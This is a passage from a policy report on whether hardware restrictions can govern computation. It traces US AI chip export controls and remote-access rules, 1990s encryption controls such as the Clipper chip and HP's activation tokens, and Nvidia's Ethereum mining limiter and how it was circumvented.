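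The 2023 thresholds also covered a consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card for gamers, which scores about 5,285. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,707.

In April 2025 the government issued a direct order requiring Nvidia to get a licence for the H20 too, and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. The H20's TPP had not changed, but officials had decided that the published formula missed something important.

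### The H200 and the terms of 2026

American policy then moved towards permitting faster chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In December President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory that is also faster. The government would take 25% of the proceeds.

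The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits where they would previously have expected to refuse it. The main conditions are:

- The chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 scores 15,832 and has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.
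- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of the shipments to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory checks a sample of the chips against the specifications in the application.
- The buyer screens its customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

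These terms fill some of the earlier gaps by covering memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure, and by limiting the number of chips as well as their speed. But the new TPP ceiling is more than four times the old threshold, high enough to allow a close relative of the chip that the 2022 rule was meant to stop.

Sales were slow to start and soon ended. Stan reported in August that Nvidia had shipped the first H200s to China that summer (*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China. If these were all H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips, enough to finish the example run in about five weeks. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not say why or for how long, according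 to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country and send its programs and data over the internet. Until recently, American rules did little about this because they dealt with where the hardware went. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap with a new rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

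The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. The example training run would take about ten years on that many chips, so the threshold allows ordinary business use but excludes frontier training.

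To account for customers who split their work across sites, the rule also combines the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. It is less clear whether this definition covers separate rented clusters that exchange a few gigabytes every 20 minutes, as the participants in Covenant-72B did. About 40 clusters just below the threshold would together have as much computing power as the 30,000 chips in the example.

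Under the same rule, exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to buyers headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already supply significant computing to the affected companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's aim of hindering the training of advanced models. However, the rule applies regardless of what the chips compute, so a Chinese weather service renting 1,000 H100s would face the same restriction.

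Congress may soon go further. By 5 December 2026 it had not passed the Chip Security Act or the two other bills mentioned at the start, but their supporters had cleared the last obstacle to adding all three to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the other two. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips (the generation after the H200) for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips.

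### How large is the gap?

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared the fastest Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, the B300, with the fastest that Nvidia could export to China. When the H20 was the fastest chip it could export, the B300's TPP was 23.6 times as high. Allowing the H200 reduced the ratio to 3.54. The ratio would have been the same under the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, because the H800 and the H200 have the same TPP.

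Both figures are based on the B300's speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which older chips lack. At the end of 2025, the Washington think tank IFP knew of no frontier developer that used 4-bit arithmetic to speed up the training of large models. For 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia lists 2,500 trillion operations a second for this generation, which would make the gaps about 17-fold and 2.5-fold.

Comparing single chips is also a poor guide to what a country can train because, as GAO noted in 2000, a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Price and total supply matter more. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money, which is a small obstacle for a developer with government backing.

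IFP also estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from the AI chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to less than seven times, and possibly to little more than one. If the frontier's effective computation grows thirtyfold a year, as estimated earlier, an advantage of 21 to 49 times equals a lead of 11 to 14 months, and an advantage of seven times equals a lead of about seven months. These conversions assume that developers in both countries use equally good methods and get the same share of their country's chips.

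Smuggling makes the true advantage smaller than in the case without it, but nobody knows by how much. If every chip matched an H100, the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would be about 2% of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by then. IFP put China's entire output of AI chips in 2025 at 1% to 4% of American production, so smuggling may have added about as much to China's supply as its own factories did.

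The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, would not tell a Senate hearing in December how many chips Megaspeed had received. Megaspeed could buy chips without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Some of its chips may therefore have served Chinese developers without entering China.

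### The case that the rules work

Chinese developers have said that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to using less computation in training than the leading American developers. DeepSeek had little reason to exaggerate the shortage as an excuse for weak products, because its products were widely admired at the time.

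Buyers' behaviour also suggests that the permitted chips are not good enough. Developers pay smugglers extra for the risks they take, and rent chips in Malaysia through a company in Singapore, which is more trouble than buying them at home.

The main weakness of the 1990s limits was that anybody could buy a few dozen desktop computers and link them. An AI developer now needs tens of thousands of chips that very few factories can make. IFP expected Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to have no chip that matches the H200 before the end of 2027, and described Huawei's chips as less reliable in large clusters. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that Huawei's production will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. As long as Huawei keeps falling behind, a ban on American sales deprives China of computing power it cannot replace.

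### The case that they do not

Critics can argue that each limit lasted only until someone found a way around it. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 rule and the H20 to stay within the 2023 revision, shell companies could buy the banned chips, and Chinese firms could rent chips that were never exported to China. The rules have become more thorough, but McGuire notes that companies can still sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a licence. The government has also weakened its own limits, most obviously by approving the H200.

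Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that controls like these rarely work for long. Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, but the machines spread to the United States and continental Europe before it lifted the ban in the mid-nineteenth century. They add that a ban gives the excluded country a strong reason to develop its own technology, and that Chinese memory makers are quickly catching up with the leaders.

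IFP disputes that last argument. It points out that China was already subsidising its chipmakers and steering customers towards them, and would probably continue whether or not it could buy American chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators barred imports of the H20, a chip the US was willing to export. Some of China's shortage is therefore its own government's choice, which makes it harder to attribute all of it to the American rules.

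The textile example also covers several decades, while the advantage at stake in AI is about a year. Like the slowdowns discussed earlier, a delay of that length can preserve a lead but cannot keep a capability out of China permanently. If Chinese factories begin making chips like the H200 in large numbers, even the delay may be lost, because a threshold of 4,800 will then restrict few sellers other than American ones.

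## What happened to hardware built to restrict cryptography?

The limits on supercomputers and AI chips apply regardless of what the buyer computes. In the 1990s the United States also tried to restrict one workload, encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Engineers designed chips to enforce that policy.

### What the policy tried to prevent

American intelligence agencies intercept foreign messages, and the police tap suspects' phones. Both feared that strong encryption would make what they intercepted unintelligible. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), said that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets withhold information "vital to national security interests". Until 1996 the law treated encryption products as munitions. A company needed a licence for each foreign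 customer, and getting one could take months.

Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that American export rules held back encryption even within the United States, where people could use any encryption they liked. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy worked for 40 of its 50 years.

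From 1992, companies could easily export certain products with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion such keys, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles that work, so the same computer would need about 5,500 years for a 56-bit key. Strong encryption takes about as much computation as weak encryption, so users hardly notice the difference, and customers asked for 128-bit keys.

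Encryption takes so little computation that it is hard to ban through hardware. In the earlier example, a sender willing to wait a minute could tolerate a 60,000-fold slowdown, so almost any processor can do the work of a missing encryption chip. The software is also easy to copy. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and a grand jury investigated him for over a year. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program as a book in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not challenge the publication. The investigation ended without charges or an explanation, and Diffie and Landau suggest that the book may have been the reason.

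### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the government's standard cipher. Officials worried that criminals would buy it, so they persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a chip called Clipper, which used a cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA). They announced the chip in April 1993. Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

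Clipper used a secret cipher called Skipjack, with 80-bit keys. Before two chips could hold an encrypted conversation, they had to exchange an access field for law enforcement. The police could then listen in as follows:

1. They recorded the call, including the access field.
2. They opened the field with a key common to all Clipper chips. Inside were the chip's serial number and a locked copy of the key for that call.
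3. They took the serial number and their legal authority to two government agencies, each of which held one part of that chip's own key.
4. They combined the parts, unlocked the key for the call and decrypted the recording.

Combining the parts meant comparing them bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differed and 0 wherever they matched. For example, 0110 and 1101 give 1011. Either part alone revealed nothing about the key, so a corrupt official at one agency could not have eavesdropped on anyone.

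A Clipper chip would not decrypt a conversation until it had received a valid access field. The chip was meant to allow only encryption that the government could read. Its tamper-resistant package kept its cipher, Skipjack, secret. Otherwise, anybody could have run Skipjack in software and left out the access field.

In 1994 Blaze found that a user could use Clipper's strong encryption while preventing the government from reading the conversation. NIST, the government's standards agency, replied on 2 June in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that users' privacy was unaffected and that the technique could add 28 minutes to the start of a phone call. It added that the designers had known the access feature could be defeated with enough effort, and that evaders would probably choose a simpler method, such as a different device or a second layer of encryption.

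This was a fair answer about phone calls, but if evasion was that easy, Clipper would mainly catch people who made no effort to avoid it. Eight days later, at a government workshop, the computer maker Compaq asked what would stop a user from encrypting data with DES before passing it to Clipper. The government could not have used the law to stop this, because the scheme was voluntary.

Customers had other reasons not to buy the chip. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994) gives its price as about $15 in lots of 10,000, and that of a fuller version called Capstone as $90. Motorola said most customers expected security at no extra cost. The software company WordPerfect saw a problem in putting a secret cipher into a program. A supplier to banks said the banks would not accept government control of the keys. Foreign customers did not trust American ciphers and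 could buy DES products in Moscow, Singapore and Stockholm.

By March 1994 the government had stored the keys for 17,000 chips. Only AT&T ever made a full product with Clipper. The product cost over $1,000 and sold mostly to the government. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a sounder access mechanism, because it made encryption expensive again when software was making it almost free. The store of keys would also have been a tempting target for spies.

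### Encryption that waits for permission

Hewlett-Packard (HP) brought a different design to the same workshop. Its International Cryptography Framework had four parts:

- A cryptographic unit contained the ciphers.
- A "national flag card", the size of a postage stamp, carried one country's rules on encryption. The unit did nothing without a valid card.
- A host system, such as a laptop or a printer, held the unit.
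- A network security server checked that the other parts were genuine.

In a hypothetical example from HP's paper, an American buyer called Tom gets a card for his palmtop computer at the post office. The card lets him encrypt messages for 30 days, and then he has to buy another. In HP's patent, excerpted in *National Security KRA Framework* (1998), a traveller swaps one country's card for another's at the border. The ciphers stay the same, but the second country's card might give its police a way to read the messages.

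By November 1996 the card had become a "policy activation token", which could be a smart card or a downloaded file. HP argued in a press release, quoted by Broiles in *HP announcement*, that the units were "exportable because they are disabled" until a token activated them. An approved organisation in each country would issue the tokens, which set the permitted ciphers and key lengths. Wayner (1998) reported in *Hewlett-Packard Granted License For Encryption System* that each token would last a year and that the issuer could not change it during that time. A government that tightened its rules might therefore have to wait up to a year for them to reach every machine.

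The American government accepted HP's argument in stages. Tech Monitor reports the first two approvals in the table, and ESJ's *Securing Global E-Commerce* (1998) reports the third. Triple DES applies the DES cipher three times.

| Date | Encryption approved | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 64-bit keys | Britain, France |
| December 1997, announced in February 1998 | 128-bit keys and triple DES | Britain, France, Germany, Denmark, Australia |
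| May 1998 | 128-bit keys and triple DES | Japan |

Other companies still needed a special licence to export encryption with keys longer than 56 bits. Doug McGowan, who ran the project at HP, told ESJ he thought officials had agreed to the latest licence partly because the lock was in hardware, which is harder to break than software. He also cited the limited number of users, all law-abiding Japanese companies, which could choose to let a third party recover their keys and had to renew their permission every year.

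The approvals came well before the products. In March 1998 Zaba, an HP employee collecting outside reactions, noted in *HP ICF/VerSecure* (1998) that the approved units did not yet seem to exist "as things you can kick". Each product also needed its own government review, according to *HP's Export Plan* (1998). Jim Lucier, an analyst at a Washington pressure group, told Wayner that "atoms cost more than bits". Critics raised this objection, that hardware is more expensive than software, against both HP's hardware and Clipper.

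Others doubted that the restrictions could be enforced. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked how a server would detect which country a computer was in, and predicted a trade in bootleg certificates (Jones, 1998, in *Dial-A-Strength Crypto on a Chip*). He also asked what else might be hidden inside a chip whose owner could not inspect it. To address such fears, HP had hired an international group of experts to look for back doors.

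In October 1998 HP and a partner announced a version for the main circuit boards of PCs, and NEC planned to sell computers with it the following year. In July 1999 *Solving the Security Puzzle* (McGowan, 1999) described the system as "still in its earliest stages of deployment" and noted that hardware takes far longer to introduce than software. In September the government announced that it would drop most of the controls that made HP's product useful. The system had therefore hardly been in use long enough for anyone to learn how well it restricted cryptography.

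HP's basic idea survives in today's export regulations. BIS's guidance, *Cryptographic Activation*, explains that the main encryption control, 5A002.a, does not cover a product while its encryption is locked. The maker must lock it with a secure mechanism, such as a licence key or a signed certificate, that is tied to one device or one customer. The controls apply once somebody activates the encryption, or from the start if the mechanism is insecure.

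The government had also considered locking whole computers. In about 1992 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, asked Trusted Information Systems how to control powerful workstations so that China and Russia could be allowed to buy them for approved uses. The company proposed an operating system that would run on only one machine, stored in memory that the user could not rewrite. A tamper-resistant box would report any interference to the United States. Proposals to license AI chips, which a later section examines, have a similar aim.

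### Snuffle and the line between hashing and encryption

A chip or law that singles out encryption needs a definition of it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, showed how hard encryption was to define by writing Snuffle, a program that turned a one-way hash function into a cipher.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length. If it is one-way, nobody can work back from the number to the message. Many hash functions were already public, and people use them to check files for errors and to sign documents. They don't encrypt anything on their own, because even the intended reader cannot recover the message.

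Two people who share a secret key can use a hash function to encrypt. Both feed it the key and a counter, and both get the same unpredictable number. Suppose the number is 17 and the first letter of the message is H, the eighth letter of the alphabet. The sender adds 17 to 8 and sends the 25th letter, Y. The receiver subtracts 17 and gets H back. An eavesdropper without the key cannot compute the number. Apart from the hash function, this cipher needs only addition and subtraction, so a rule that permits hashing on a programmable machine leaves little else to forbid.

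Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. It replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for his academic paper, his program and a set of instructions in English. It later exempted the paper. New rules in 1996 exempted printed programs but covered the same text on a floppy disk.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein sued in February 1995, arguing that the State Department's licensing rules violated his right to free speech. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. Later that year she held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The government had meanwhile moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and in 1997 Patel found those unconstitutional too.

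On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with her by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over who could publish. The court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he lacked standing to challenge them. He had helped put pressure on the government, but he never got a lasting appeals ruling that such controls were unconstitutional.

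### Chaffing and winnowing

The MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest went further than Bernstein and did without a cipher. In *Chaffing and Winnowing* (1998), he showed that authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, was enough to keep the message secret. Software that only authenticated messages was automatically approved for export.

The sender splits the message into numbered packets and adds a code to each, computed from its contents and a secret key shared with the receiver. Somebody then mixes in fake packets, the chaff, with made-up codes. Suppose a client wants a broker to buy 500 shares:

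| Packet number | Contents | Code | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy | 4417 | yes |
| 1 | Sell | 9052 | no |
| 2 | 300 shares | 2386 | no |
| 2 | 500 shares | 7101 | yes |

The broker recomputes each code with the key and throws away the packets that don't match, which authentication software does anyway. An eavesdropper can read every packet but, without the key, can't tell which codes match. Whole words might give the real message away, so Rivest's secure version puts a single bit in each real packet and pairs it with a fake packet containing the opposite bit.

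The sender in this scheme uses only exportable software. Somebody else, such as an internet provider, can add the fake packets without knowing the key, and so has nothing to hand over to the police. The police could demand the authentication key, but that key would also let them forge the sender's messages, a power governments had agreed they did not want.

Chaffing uses much more bandwidth than sending the message alone. Each packet needs about 100 bits to carry one bit of the message, and the chaff doubles that, so a 1,000-character email (8,000 bits) grows to about 1.6 million bits. At 33,600 bits a second, a common modem speed at the time, it would have taken 48 seconds to send instead of a quarter of a second.

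Rivest also described a much more efficient version. The sender first scrambles the message without a key so that nobody can read any part of it without having all of it. The packets can then hold 1,024 bits each, and only some of them need fake twins. With a message of 1,000 packets and 100 fakes, an eavesdropper would face 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and the sender would transmit only about 20% more than the original message.

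Rivest concluded that attempts to regulate secrecy by regulating encryption must fail. He acknowledged that chaffing would count as encryption if the term covered any method of keeping a message secret. A legislature could adopt that definition, but it could also cover innocent behaviour. For instance, if a provider sends two customers' authenticated messages down the same line, each customer's packets can act as chaff for the other's, even though neither customer has tried to hide anything.

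### Why most controls ended

Chaffing was more useful as an argument than as a tool, because anybody who wanted secrecy could already get PGP. By the late 1990s the controls had bigger problems. Online shopping and banking needed encryption, and foreign companies were willing to sell it. Volunteers around the world were writing open-source software, which has no single manufacturer to license. If Americans exported an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

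In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five committees responsible for it in the House of Representatives. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. They add that the armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial products, which would contain strong encryption only if companies could also export it.

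Key length mattered much less under the new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export mass-market products after a single review, and programmers could publish open-source code after notifying the government. That July the government dropped the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and several other allies. Controls remained on some sales to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting large communications networks, which are the main targets of American intelligence.

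The police could still use wiretaps. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when they encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The message or its key was usually available on a computer they could search. But these figures cover only criminal investigations, so they don't show what the intelligence agencies lost, and they predate end-to-end encryption on the largest messaging services.

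### Cheap and expensive workloads

Much of Doctorow's confidence that restrictions fail came from the example of copying, which, like encryption, takes little computation. Whether the history of encryption supports his view for AI depends on which AI workload a regulator wants to restrict. The table uses the earlier examples of a short message, a training run on 30,000 chips and a model with 8 billion weights. The last row applies a 200-fold slowdown, about the same factor by which Rivest's simpler method increases bandwidth.

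| | Encrypting a message | Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1 million | 10²⁶ | 16 billion per token |
| Time at a billion operations a second | a thousandth of a second | 3 billion years | 16 seconds per token |
| Effect of a 200-fold slowdown | a fifth of a second | 53 years instead of 96 days | 1 second per token on an H100 instead of 4.8 milliseconds |

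An inefficient substitute is good enough for encryption, but an equally inefficient substitute for ordinary training would not help a developer, because the run would still take decades. The legal weakness that Bernstein and Rivest exposed also applies to training, since a rule against backward passes would not cover training methods that use only forward runs. But the developer needs a substitute that is both outside the rule and nearly as fast as the original.

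The market for AI chips is also different. Customers could refuse Clipper and HP's units because competing software cost almost nothing. Someone who refuses a locked AI chip has to find another chip of similar power, and few factories can make one. Because of this scarcity, publishing a program could do far less to spread frontier training than it did to spread encryption. A printed copy of PGP gave the reader everything needed to encrypt, but someone with a printed training program would still need 30,000 accelerators.

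The encryption controls worked best on people who used whatever came with their computers, and worst on anyone determined to have secrecy. Controls on AI chips could work better against determined developers, who would still need the chips. But chip controls would face some of the same objections as HP's design. Foreign buyers would suspect a back door, officials would have to work out where each device was, and whoever issued the permissions would have to keep the signing keys safe.

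Running a finished model is much more like encryption than training one is. Training may take a data centre, but anyone with the weights of a small model can run it on a cheap computer, and a patient user can tolerate a 200-fold slowdown. Once a developer has published such a model, a chip designed to block it would probably be no more effective than Clipper was.

Workloads also become faster and cheaper to run. At the start of the twentieth century people encrypted messages by hand, slowly and with many mistakes, and by its end computers could encrypt a billion bits a second. If the cost of training a given model keeps falling about ninefold a year, as estimated earlier, a run that costs $190 million today would cost about $30,000 in four years. By then, a ban on that run would have many of the problems that defeated the ban on encryption.

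## What happened to products sold with functions removed or limited?

Companies also restrict hardware for commercial reasons, and their customers can often make money by removing the restriction. These products are therefore a better test than Hewlett-Packard's encryption units, which hardly reached the market. How hard a restriction is to remove depends a good deal on where it is in the product.

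### Where a restriction can sit

Suppose a company wants to sell a cheap gaming card that nobody will use for more lucrative work. It could design the chip without the circuits needed for that work. Buyers would then have to emulate the missing circuits, which is slower.

Chipmakers routinely build a full chip and disable part of it at the factory, because a chip with a faulty core can still sell as a cheaper model. When they run short of faulty chips, they disable working cores to meet demand for the cheaper model. In 2009, owners of some AMD Phenom II processors found that certain motherboards could switch the disabled cores back on, though some of those cores were faulty. Nobody is known to have reactivated the idle circuits in Nvidia's H20.

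The company could also put a limiter in the driver (the program through which the operating system controls the card) or in the firmware (the software stored on the card). The circuits behind the limiter can still run at full speed. Finally, the company could restrict the card's use in the licence. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce gaming drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency and other blockchain work. A term like this may deter a large company with lawyers, but it doesn't change what the card can do.

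### Nvidia's mining limiter

Three years later, Nvidia was trying to keep its gaming cards away from cryptocurrency miners. Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running a hash function repeatedly with different inputs until one gave a small enough result. A miner's income depended on the number of attempts per second, called the hash rate, and graphics cards could make many. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, put the earnings of one RTX 3090 card at about $15 a day. Miners bought cards in bulk, and gamers found them sold out.

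On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced a limiter for its next card, the RTX 3060. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, explained that the driver would detect Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Detecting Ethereum mining was easier than telling training from inference, because every Ethereum miner had to compute the same public function. Even so, Billy Tallis, commenting under Smith and Cutress's article, expected the detector to slow down programs that weren't mining, but the problems that followed were different.

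Halving the speed made mining less profitable but not unprofitable. An unrestricted RTX 3060 could make a profit of about $5 a day, so at its list price of $329 it would pay for itself in 66 days. At half that profit it would take 132 days, or somewhat longer if the card's electricity use did not also fall by half.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quoted Nvidia as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented users from removing the limiter. Smith and Cutress doubted that the limiter would last, pointing out that miners had to crack only one driver, which every RTX 3060 could then use.

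In March a rumour spread that Chinese miners had already bypassed the limiter. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) found that the screenshot behind the rumour showed a card mining Conflux, a currency the limiter didn't restrict. Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert, told The Block that only an Nvidia employee could get around the restriction.

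Four days later, news broke that Nvidia itself had accidentally released a driver that let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed. The driver, a test version meant for developers, left out part of the limiter's code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver had a genuine Nvidia signature, which the cards accepted, and no expiry date. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. The driver did less damage than it could have because it ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

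Nvidia could fix the problem only in new cards. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would not work with the faulty driver. Wuebbling then announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have a limiter, with the label "Lite Hash Rate" on the box. Cards customers already owned kept their full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* lists no limited version of the RTX 3090.

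The revised limiter lasted longer. On 15 August 2021, a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised the speed of limited cards from 50% to between 68% and 70% of normal, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* gives the new speed of an RTX 3060 Ti as up to 41 million hashes a second, compared with about 60 million without a limiter.

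In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash restored full speed on nearly all the limited cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 million hashes a second to between 108 and 110 million. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reports that NiceHash soon afterwards reached 90% of full speed on two newer models, which had a third version of the limiter.

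| Date | Event | Ethereum speed of the affected cards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | about 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's developer driver leaves it out | up to 100% |
| May 2021 | Nvidia ships new cards with a revised limiter | about 50% |
| August 2021 | NBMiner partly defeats it | 68% to 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash defeats it on most cards | 100%, or 90% on two models |
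| October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limiter | 100% |

A miner who bought a limited card in late May 2021 would have mined Ethereum at 50% of full speed for about two and a half months, then at 70% for about eight and a half. That averages about 65%, so the limiter cost the miner roughly a third of the card's Ethereum income over nearly a year. Some miners made up part of the loss by mining a second currency at the same time.

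A way to defeat the limiter was clearly worth money. One program that promised to unlock the cards was malware. In early 2022 a gang that had broken into Nvidia's systems reportedly demanded that the company remove the limiter, according to PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers*.

Mining was already in decline when NiceHash fully defeated the limiter. An RTX 3080 Ti made about $3.50 a day and would have needed nearly a year to pay for itself. Ethereum abandoned mining on 15 September 2022, so the full defeat gave miners only about four months of extra income. About a month after that date, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer slowed the cards.

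It is harder to say whether the limiter achieved its stated purpose of getting more cards to gamers. Card prices were falling by May 2022, but mining profits were falling too, which alone would have reduced demand.

### The currencies that the limiter ignored

Miners wanted money and did not much care which currency they mined. According to Guru3D's *RTX 3080 Ti mining limiter also affects other cryptocurrencies*, the limiter slowed Ethereum Classic and Ergo as well as Ethereum, but Conflux and Ravencoin ran at full speed. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that a tester who got an RTX 3060 early found it could make about $6.50 a day from other currencies. This is algorithmic substitution again, because the limiter covered only some mining algorithms and miners could earn money with others.

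Other currencies could not profitably absorb all of Ethereum's miners, though. A currency pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, so each miner's share shrinks as more people join. When Ethereum ended mining, all its miners had to look for an alternative at once, and PC Gamer reported that no other currency was profitable enough. Nvidia had been right to concentrate on Ethereum. A regulator who wants to restrict AI training lacks this advantage, because developers can switch to an uncovered training method without making it less useful for others.

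### Mining-only cards

Nvidia announced the limiter together with CMP, a range of cards for professional miners. These cards had no display outputs, so gamers could not plug a monitor into them. Smith and Cutress thought the cards would probably be more successful than the limiter, because Nvidia could decide how many chips went to miners and how many to gamers.

Miners had reasons to prefer gaming cards anyway. The 90HX, the fastest of Nvidia's CMP mining cards announced that day, computed 86 million hashes a second using 320 watts, or about 0.27 million per watt. The RTX 3080 gaming card computed 98 million using 224 watts, or about 0.44 million per watt. Nvidia supplied the figures for the 90HX and a mining website supplied those for the RTX 3080, so the test conditions may have differed. A miner could also sell a gaming card to a gamer when the boom ended, but would struggle to find a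 buyer for a card with no display output. That difficulty suited Nvidia, whose sales had suffered after the previous boom when miners sold large numbers of used cards.

The missing outputs did not prevent AI work, which does not need a screen, and hobbyists have since bought used mining cards to run small language models. Memory limits this use more, because the first CMP cards had between 6 and 10 gigabytes and the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16. Compressing the weights from 16 bits each to 4 reduces the memory needed to about 4 gigabytes, so the model fits on any of these cards.

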